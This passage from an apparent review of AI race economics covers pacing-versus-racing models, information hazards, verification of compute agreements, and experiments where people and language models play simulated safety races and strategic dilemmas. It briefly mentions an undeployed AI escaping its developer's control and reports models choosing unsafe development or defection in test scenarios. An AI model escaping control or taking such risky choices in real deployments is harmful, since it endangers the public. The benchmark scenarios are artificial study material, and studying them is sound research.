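At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, which is worth 0.4 against 0.345 for racing. But the leader in the last payoff column is 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces, it avoids danger for 0.2 units of time, but then the rival catches up and the race begins anyway. Pacing is then worth 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader races.

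If the same rival will pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370, and the leader should slow down. The technology, the danger and the firms' preferences are identical in both cases. The leader needs to know what its rival will do after catching up, but it can't determine that from anything it can observe today.

The rival's behaviour in the meantime doesn't show which equilibrium the companies are in, because a follower goes at full speed in both. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a follower that races while the leader pauses is trying to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, it only wants to draw level, because a leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is close. So a company that slows down and sees its rival speed up can't conclude that restraint has failed.

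Heads of leading companies have described preferences that fit the middle regime. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that a pause would be better for the world but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange. In the middle regime, firms with these preferences don't need an enforceable agreement, because neither wants to speed up as long as it expects the other not to.

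That expectation may be hard to create. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a forthcoming book by Kevin Roose to argue that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI each believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Someone could believe that without believing the others would break a pace, or vice versa. But a chief executive who holds both beliefs will race in the middle regime even if he would much rather not.

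Public statements can help if they change what each company expects of the others. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge could be enough to move firms from one equilibrium to the other in the middle regime, but it would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is dominant. The statement is better evidence of what employees want than of what their employers will do, because it doesn't commit any company to a speed.

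### What keeps a firm from breaking away

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a developer that raced alone got the best payoff, 4. Fudenberg and Koh's firms never get that chance. If one speeds up, the other sees it immediately and goes just as fast, so the first firm gains no lead and ends up with the payoff from a joint race. Its real choice is between 0.4 for pacing and 0.345 for racing together. (If firms can hide their progress, the temptation returns.)

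They show this first with strategies that depend only on the current values of both firms' capabilities and the safe level. Equilibria in such strategies are called *Markov perfect*. Neither firm punishes the other for past behaviour. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the firm that is ahead decides whether staying ahead is worth the danger. When both firms are at the safe level, both pace.

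A grim trigger, with an endless race as the punishment, also works. Fudenberg and Koh prove that it sustains permanent pacing whenever each firm does at least as well from pacing as from racing at every point along the path. If racing were to become the better option at some later level of capability, a firm would break away then.

The threat must also be believable, so the proof requires that the hazard never exceed the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*. Suppose a firm gets slightly ahead and its rival threatens to race forever in response. With a constant hazard of 0.9, each firm's best response to an endless race is to keep racing, so both would carry out the threat. At 1.2, a firm with a lead would rather slow down, so its threat to race in every situation is not believable. Very dangerous technology therefore undermines the grim trigger, though the firms can still pace with the strategies that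 depend only on the current position.

Firms that restrain each other for profit can still endanger the public. If they are patient and progress is very profitable, both can do better than pacing by taking turns to race while the other waits. During its turn, a firm's profits grow at the full rate *a*, without the losses from a rival's progress, and each firm is willing to wait because its own turn will come. These turns can take them above the safe level. The arrangement only works if *a* exceeds the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. It wouldn't work in the worked example, where *a* is 2 and the sum is 3.9.

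### Faster safety research, patience and rivalry

Faster safety research lets firms that follow the safe level move faster, so they give up less by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs drop from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is then the only equilibrium, whereas both equilibria were possible before. Faster research also makes racing less dangerous, since racing firms pull away from the safe level more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong.

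Even very fast safety research may not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the safe level, and the other figures are unchanged. When *g* is 0.5, racing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. As *g* approaches 1, that limit drops only to 4, because racers' distance above the safe level grows slowly, and so does the hazard they face.

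Patience helps here because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers late in a race, whereas in ordinary repeated games it helps because a patient player cares more about future punishment. It therefore matters only if the hazard grows with distance. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs. If the hazard rises by 6.41 per unit of distance, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. For a more patient firm, with a discount rate of 2, it is about 1.12, which is past the upper cutoff.

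If a rival's progress hurts more, so that *b* rises from 1 to 1.5 while *a* stays at 2, the lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.25, because firms that do each other more harm by racing have more to gain from stopping together. But if the extra harm comes from taking more of the rival's customers, *a* should rise too. With *a* at 2.5 and *b* at 1.5, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5 and the upper one rises to 1.25, so racing remains an equilibrium at hazards that would previously have ruled it out.

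### When the firms start too late

So far we have assumed that the firms start at the safe level. If they are already above it, they must pause until research catches up, giving up growth while the danger continues. If they are far enough above it, pausing is worse for them than racing forever.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, that distance is only about 0.06. If a unit of time is ten years, two evenly matched firms will pause if they are less than about seven and a half months of full-speed progress above the safe level, a gap that safety research would take 15 months to close. If they are further above it, they race forever, although the same firms would have paced forever if they had started earlier.

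Greater danger doesn't reliably make firms more willing to pause. The distance at which they will still pause rises to about 0.17 when the hazard is raised to 5, but falls to 0.15 when it is raised to 10. When existing systems are that dangerous, a firm is unlikely to survive the wait, so it has less reason to give up profits now for safety later.

A large lead can also prevent pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader at the safe level will wait for a follower that is less than about 0.29 behind, or roughly three years of full-speed progress on the ten-year scale. If the follower is further back, the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader paces however far behind the follower is. Even then, a leader that is already above the safe level may race a little further before it pauses, to benefit from its lead for longer.

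Fudenberg and Koh also set an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium. A firm can always pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to survive, which guarantees it a minimum payoff. An outcome with too much risk would give the firms less than that minimum, so it can't be an equilibrium. This result requires safety research to move at more than half the firms' top speed, so it doesn't cover the worked example, where safety research moves at exactly half.

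### How well the assumptions hold

The case for mutual restraint depends mostly on the assumption that a disaster would end both firms' profits. A loss of control over AI would fit that assumption, as would an accident that led governments to close down the industry. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who'll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman expects the danger of AI going rogue to be a shared problem and being first to matter only in some areas. But many accidents would hurt mainly the company responsible and might send its customers to the rival. That would give the careless firm a stronger reason for caution but the rival less reason to join a slowdown.

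The firms in the model also care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that if they gave any weight to the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain. Development costs would also make pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that slows down saves money. *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) cites a view reported by Axios that pacing could improve Anthropic's finances by cutting its computing costs.

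Fast growth is a more serious obstacle. Suppose racing alone would double a firm's profits every year, a rival's racing would cancel half of that growth, and safety research moves at half speed. The hazard cutoffs are then about 17% and 35% a year. In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the total risk are 5% to 10%, with no yearly rate. Firms that cared only about profit would therefore race if they believed those surveys. They would pace only if they saw much more danger than the typical researcher does, or expected much less from racing.

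Firms can change how fast safety research advances. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that competition itself improves safety because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", which gives labs a "strong natural incentive" to fix the problem (quoted in Kitson 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). If he is right, *g* is higher than it would be without competition, and firms give up less by pacing. But customers pay for agents that follow their instructions, and that may not be enough to prevent a disaster that also harms people who never bought the product. Each firm would also be tempted to leave expensive shared safety work to the other.

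Safety researchers may also need to study the newest models. If so, a pause would slow safety research too, and the firms would have to wait longer for the safe level to rise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the safe level rises at the same speed whether the firms race or stop.

Modeling only two firms is less of a problem if all the firms see the same danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends once every firm has stopped, and they explain how one of their results extends to any number of firms. When going further is no longer worthwhile even for a firm whose rivals have all stopped, the last active firm will stop. The second-to-last firm knows this and stops too, and so on back to the first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more firms make the race worse, but the firms in their model can't respond to what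 their rivals do.

### A third developer who doubts the danger

Mutual restraint fails if one firm won't stop racing. Suppose two developers believe the hazard is 0.9 and are pacing, while a third believes it is 0.3. The third expects at least 0.435 from racing and only 0.4 from pacing. It therefore races whatever the others do, like the earlier sceptic in deadlock, and a grim trigger can't deter it.

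The model has only two firms, but its results show how they should respond to a third that doubts the danger. Once the doubter catches up, it determines how far the most advanced AI is above the safe level. The other two can no longer reduce the danger by pacing, so they race as well. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader with a small lead would race before the doubter caught up. At 1.2, it would pace only until its lead was gone. A single developer that doubts the danger can therefore end restraint between two that are convinced of it, even if those two trust each other completely.

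Zuckerberg says that no industry-wide slowdown is necessary, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Neither has ruled out stopping at some point. The article reports that Huang would pause if a company thought it had lost control or its product was unsafe, and that Zuckerberg wants most computing power to go to serving people instead of a race towards self-improving AI. Their disagreement with Amodei is partly about where the safe level is, which the model assumes both firms can see.

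Developers don't need certainty about each other to hold back. In the main example of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and a firm takes two time units on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If the firms believe the chance that their rival is willing to stop is below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race forever. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing forever. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth about 10 in this example, compared with 1.2 for an endless race and 0.7 for stopping alone beside a rival that never stops. Firms would need more trust in each other if less were at stake.

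A doubter also has to be fast enough to matter. All the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the same top speed, but a developer whose top speed is below *g* can never catch up with firms pacing at *g*. If *g* is 0.5, a developer that starts 0.1 behind needs 0.2 time units to catch up at a speed of 1 and a full unit at 0.6. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can pace because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. This advantage would help only if computing power limits how fast China can advance, and Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed or China pooled its chips. The advantage would not restrain a doubter inside the United States with plenty of chips of its own.

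The others could also pay the doubter to slow down. In the two-firm example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.9 expects to gain about 0.055 if both pace instead of racing, while a doubter who believes it is 0.3 expects to lose about 0.035. A payment between those amounts would leave both better off by their own estimates, and if the first firm paid in instalments, it could stop as soon as the doubter sped up. But they would need a contract, and competition authorities would probably object to one company paying another to delay its products.

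## What rivals can see of each other's progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace because each sees immediately when the other speeds up. Real developers use their newest models internally before outsiders know what those models can do. Whether more openness would help depends on what it reveals. A rival might learn how capable a developer's AI is, how the developer built it, or whether the developer is keeping a promise. Information about capability can make a race calmer or more reckless, while information about methods helps the rival catch up. A deal needs evidence that both sides are keeping their promises, but inspectors looking for that evidence usually see a lot of other information too.

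### When knowing the score raises the risk

The examples from the contest model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team raises its score by cutting safety, mostly assumed that everyone knew everyone's capability. The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. For two teams, it gives these risks of disaster:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
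|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing take every precaution. If one of them lowered its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise only from 50% to 55%, because differences in capability usually decide the race. That gain isn't worth a 10% chance of ruining the win.

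Knowing a rival's capability does the most harm when two strong teams are close. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one picks a safety level of 0.95, since it thinks it is probably well ahead. If each knows both, the stronger team can pick only 0.1, the size of the gap.

In the last row, teams are safer when they can see their rival's progress. Teams there mind losing less, so a leader that can see a gap of 0.5 takes every precaution. A team that can't see the gap has to allow for a rival close behind, and even the strongest possible team picks a safety level of only 0.67. Developers know roughly how good their own models are, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns, and neither is always safer.

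### Whether a small lead decides the race

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the danger of openness to that model's extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. They add luck and define *decisiveness* as how strongly a lead in the score affects the chance of winning. Under a common formula for such contests, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 99% of the time when it is 50.

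They find that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capabilities, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. When a race is very decisive, the corner-cutting effect is larger, and public information is more dangerous than private information. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps a team less, so most teams that can see where they stand put more effort into safety, while those that can't keep taking risks. Public information is then often safer.

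People's views on openness should therefore depend on how they expect the technology to develop. If several developers can sell similar products and overtake each other from year to year, publishing capabilities probably makes the race safer. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, so that a lead of weeks becomes permanent, has reason to fear what two developers would do if they knew they were almost tied.

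The Manhattan Project shows the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to proceed partly to American uncertainty about how far Germany had got.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If losers' systems are dangerous too, overall safety depends on every team's precautions, and each team can rely on those of the others. Suppose overall safety is the average of two teams' safety levels. A team that cuts its own level by 0.2 gets all the extra speed but lowers overall safety by only 0.1. This is a form of *moral hazard*, where someone takes more risk because others bear part of the harm. Losers also tend to be the weaker teams, which take the fewest precautions. For both reasons,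 the risk rises as overall safety depends more on the losers, whatever the teams know about each other.

### The gain from cheating before anyone notices

The teams in these contests have no agreement, so information can only change how hard each one races. Developers trying to hold a common pace also need information to catch cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it. Each firm now sees its rival's capability only at deployment, which is also when profits and danger begin.

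With the figures used before (*a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and a constant hazard of 0.55, just above the lower cutoff of 0.5, pacing is worth 0.400 to a firm per unit of current profit, and a joint race is worth 0.392. With no delay, speeding up only starts a joint race, so neither firm does it.

Now suppose the delay is 0.1. A firm that secretly races gains 0.1 in capability before its rival finds out, while the rival, still pacing, gains 0.05. Once the rival also races, both firms move at full speed, so the first firm keeps its lead of 0.05. That lead makes its profits about 5% higher than in a race that started level. Cheating is now worth 0.410, more than pacing, so the firms can't sustain the slower pace.

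At this hazard, pacing is possible only if the delay is at most 0.042, or about five months if a unit of time is ten years. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.61, or about six years, because firms that see more danger have more to lose from a race. If everything happened about three and a half times as fast, so that racing alone doubled a firm's profits every year, the two limits would be six weeks and 21 months.

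Pacing fails below the lower cutoff, no matter how short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, it can hold at any delay, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never reacted. Whatever the delay, both firms could also end up racing.

The model leaves out the danger from AIs that have not yet been deployed. If one escaped its developer's control, it would put the cheat at risk before the cheat had earned anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But the rival would bear the same risk without knowing it.

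### When faster news backfires

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a different decision, whether to stop for good when a rival takes time to notice. In their main example, if neither firm ever stops, disaster comes after one time unit on average. If each firm knows the other is willing to stop, endless racing is an equilibrium only when news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. A firm will stop first even when news takes nearly that long, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a small chance of surviving until the rival notices is enough.

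Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both may continue past the point where they should have stopped. This contest is shorter when firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, because the firm that holds out gains a lead only until it hears the news.

Faster news can do harm when the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, two willing firms may both stop immediately. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm can learn soon enough whether its rival has stopped that it waits for proof before stopping itself. Below 0.56 units, the rival can respond quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile, so endless racing is no longer certain.

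In this example, the trap exists only when the chance of a willing rival is between about 7% and 12%, but it shows that a partial improvement in monitoring may not help. Developers who trust each other that little may need a large improvement, or an agreed date on which both stop.

### A pause that gets harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

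But each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The follower needs only 8.6 months if it starts cheating in month 12, and only 5.7 if it starts in month 24. The gap in capability is the same as on the first day, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

Imperfect monitoring can deter cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the leader doesn't respond in time. If the leader catches the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so governments that want security as well as deterrence would need much more monitoring.

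As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat, which makes monitoring more expensive. In month 12, monitoring uses up 1.2 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. After month 18.9, it would cost more than the gain, so neither country would pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that date to month 31.8. If the follower instead made a verified promise to match the leader's safety research, the date would be month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

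The moratorium paper found that evenly matched states could agree to a pause more easily than unequal ones. Gan's model adds a difficulty for evenly matched states, since a follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, no deal between them could start.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring costs, so these dates illustrate a mechanism and don't predict how long a treaty would last. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. In the scenario behind the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. If the game uses the risks from that scenario, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. Its threat to restart the race becomes believable only in month 6.1, after safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the deal fails in month 10.4.

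### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Gan counts the money and effort monitoring takes but not the secrets it reveals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider those secrets the main obstacle to arms control. A state can always prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect, so fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

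In Gan's figures for month 12, each country is only 0.3 better off under the deal than in a race, after paying for monitoring. If the inspections also exposed secrets worth more than 0.3, the deal would fail nearly seven months before Gan's date.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons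 that each superpower could monitor by itself.

AI data centres are large and visible, but they mix permitted and forbidden work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what an inspector might need to know to check that a training run stayed below a limit, including how the chips are connected and what they are computing. From the same information, the inspector could work out how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites serve national security. Daley adds that better analysis, including by AI, helps an inspector draw such conclusions from data that looked harmless when the country handed it over. Better monitoring technology can therefore make a deal less likely. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes a similar point about small satellites and drones, whose value for arms control depends partly on whether a state can show that it controls the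 information it collects.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article for AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read code, internal messages and records of computer use. They accept that this would reduce secrecy, but argue that it would change little, because employees change jobs, publish research and can be bribed, and a determined state can steal most of what it wants.

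If they are right, the leader loses less from inspections than the arms control cases suggest. But stealing methods takes time, and under the proposal the follower would get them at once. It could use them the day the pause ended, or the day it decided to cheat. The leader would therefore give up part of its lead in exchange for proof that the follower had stopped.

### What verification can do in 2026

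In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the verification of an AI agreement into three tasks: policing the chips inspectors know about, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect policing known chips to work, because inspectors can have the power cut if other checks leave doubts. Tracking new chips is feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the special memory these chips need.

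Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as dangerous work comes to need fewer of them. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI located data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Governments could find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites and had no spies. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and assess only technical feasibility, which leaves out legal and political obstacles.

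Export controls on AI chips offer a chance to practise verification methods that a future treaty could also use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists checks such as asking buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. These checks would detect violations but not punish them.

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as ready to use, though they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can't yet carry out the most demanding audits, which would include surprise visits, destructive tests of hardware and constant checks for deception.

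Between visits, inspectors would rely on *compute accounting*, which means checking that a data centre's chips did the work its owner declared and nothing else. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. Each side would then repeat some of the declared work on computers it trusts and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches one such device. Both proposals are still designs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, judged that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

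A ban on certain kinds of research would be harder to check than a limit on training. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), checks on monitored chips can't rule out that someone is developing better algorithms in a secret data centre. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually all the relevant chips. Inspectors can't rely on examining the models either, because the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) found that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings can't reliably prove anything to another party.

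Inspectors can therefore more easily check how a developer uses its chips than how capable its unreleased models are. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company, could report on the models themselves. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using them to shorten or remove the delay before rivals see internal progress, and name the evaluation group METR as an example. An evaluator could reveal how capable a model is without revealing how the company built it, which would avoid much of the leakage that worries Daley.

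This can sustain a pace only if the results reach the company's rivals quickly. In the example with the five-month limit, a report that came out after six months would be too late to deter cheating. Without any deal to slow down, prompt reports could even make a close and decisive race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A report on an American company would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted the evaluator.

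## How people and AI models behave in simulated AI races

A developer may depart from equilibrium play even when it knows exactly what its rival is doing. Researchers have looked for such departures by putting people, and more recently AI models, into simulated races. The players have far less at stake than a real company or government, but researchers can run the same race many times and change one thing at a time.

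### People racing for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each person ran one of two companies in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also immediately earned more points, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

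After each round, the players saw what their rival had chosen and who was ahead. The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

A winner that had taken risks could then lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner that had been unsafe in half its rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser always kept its points from each round.

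The race lasts nine rounds on average, so two companies that are always safe can each expect 59 points. Two that are always unsafe can each expect 61 points if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. In the low-risk group, both companies do slightly better when both are unsafe, so unsafe play there is not a failure of cooperation. In the other two groups, both would do better if both were safe, but a company can beat an always-safe rival by being unsafe just once and finishing half a step ahead.

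In equilibrium, companies are unsafe nearly all the time when the risk is 10% or 60%, but at 90% they start safe and then copy their rival. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a company that starts safe and then copies stays half a step behind and loses. It can still expect about 17 points, compared with 7 if it matched the rival from the start and tied, because only winners can suffer a setback.

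People behaved quite differently. From the second round on, they made unsafe choices 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to be more cautious at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected people who like risky gambles to make more unsafe choices, but found no such link. They added the 10% group only after the first results came in.

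A rival's behaviour predicted people's choices better. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This resembles the conditional safety of the evolutionary models. It doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because both players were also reacting to what had happened earlier.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Companies that were behind were more likely to be unsafe mainly after rounds in which both companies had been safe. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version that averaged over all situations, companies that were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, perhaps by chance. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because unsafe choices put a company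 ahead.

The experiment gives some reason to think that seeing one company act cautiously encourages another to do the same. It can't show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. Participants also couldn't talk, make agreements or harm anyone else. Someone with two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake may pay less attention to the odds than a company's board would.

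### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the race with seven large language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano made it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The table shows how often players were unsafe at each maximum risk. The prediction comes from the evolutionary model behind the experiment. The figures for people leave out the first round.

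| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every choice at 10% and in almost none at 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was also nearly always safe at 60%, where the equilibrium is to race. If so, two copies of it reached the better of the two simple outcomes each time, both racing when that had the higher payoff and both holding back otherwise. A company playing against a different model couldn't assume that both sides would make the same choice.

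The "extreme policies" in the paper's full title refer mostly to how little each model's play varied compared with people's. The researchers sorted the human players into four rough types. The two largest were cautious starters (39%) and aggressive starters who then responded to their rival (50%). GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter in 99% of its games. The Gemini models were aggressive starters in 77% to 83% of theirs, and almost never cautious ones. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the common patterns that a second sorting method found. So a model can match people's average without playing like them, and a simulation that replaces a varied industry with copies of one model will probably understate how much companies differ.

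Only the two GPT models played versions with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its choices, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily as companies were added, although one might expect that from the contest models in which more rivals make a race more dangerous. But adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races per model at each combination of risk and group size.

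GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it was unsafe more often when it was leading (63%) than when it was last (50%).

Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate of unsafe play therefore depends heavily on who writes its instructions. People's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to how they played.

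The models may not have understood the race either. The researchers tested comprehension in depth on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers described the same game using different stories, how often it played unsafe ranged from never to about a third of the time. If the other models have similar weaknesses, some of their "risky" choices may be miscalculations.

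### Dilemmas with and without a story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,535 scenarios to test what models do when they face a single decision with much more at stake than in the repeated races. GPT-5.1 went through about 1,600 entries in a database of AI risks kept at MIT and picked out those that involved several parties making strategic choices. It then wrote scenarios to fit six standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, and discarded those that were unrealistic or didn't fit. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

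Each of 15 models made the choices for both sides. Overall, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases, with rates of 47% in the prisoner's dilemma, 57% in the stag hunt and 77% in chicken. Results varied much more between models than between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached that outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time.

Defection is the dominant strategy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so we shouldn't read the other 39% as mistakes. We learn more from the failures in the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting on a rival that cooperates. GPT-5.2 still reached the best joint outcome in only 31% of those scenarios.

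Presentation also affected the results here. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken about 11 percentage points less often on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time. The game and its textbook answer almost certainly appear many times in the models' training data. In games where the players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the list of options lowered success by about 10 points.

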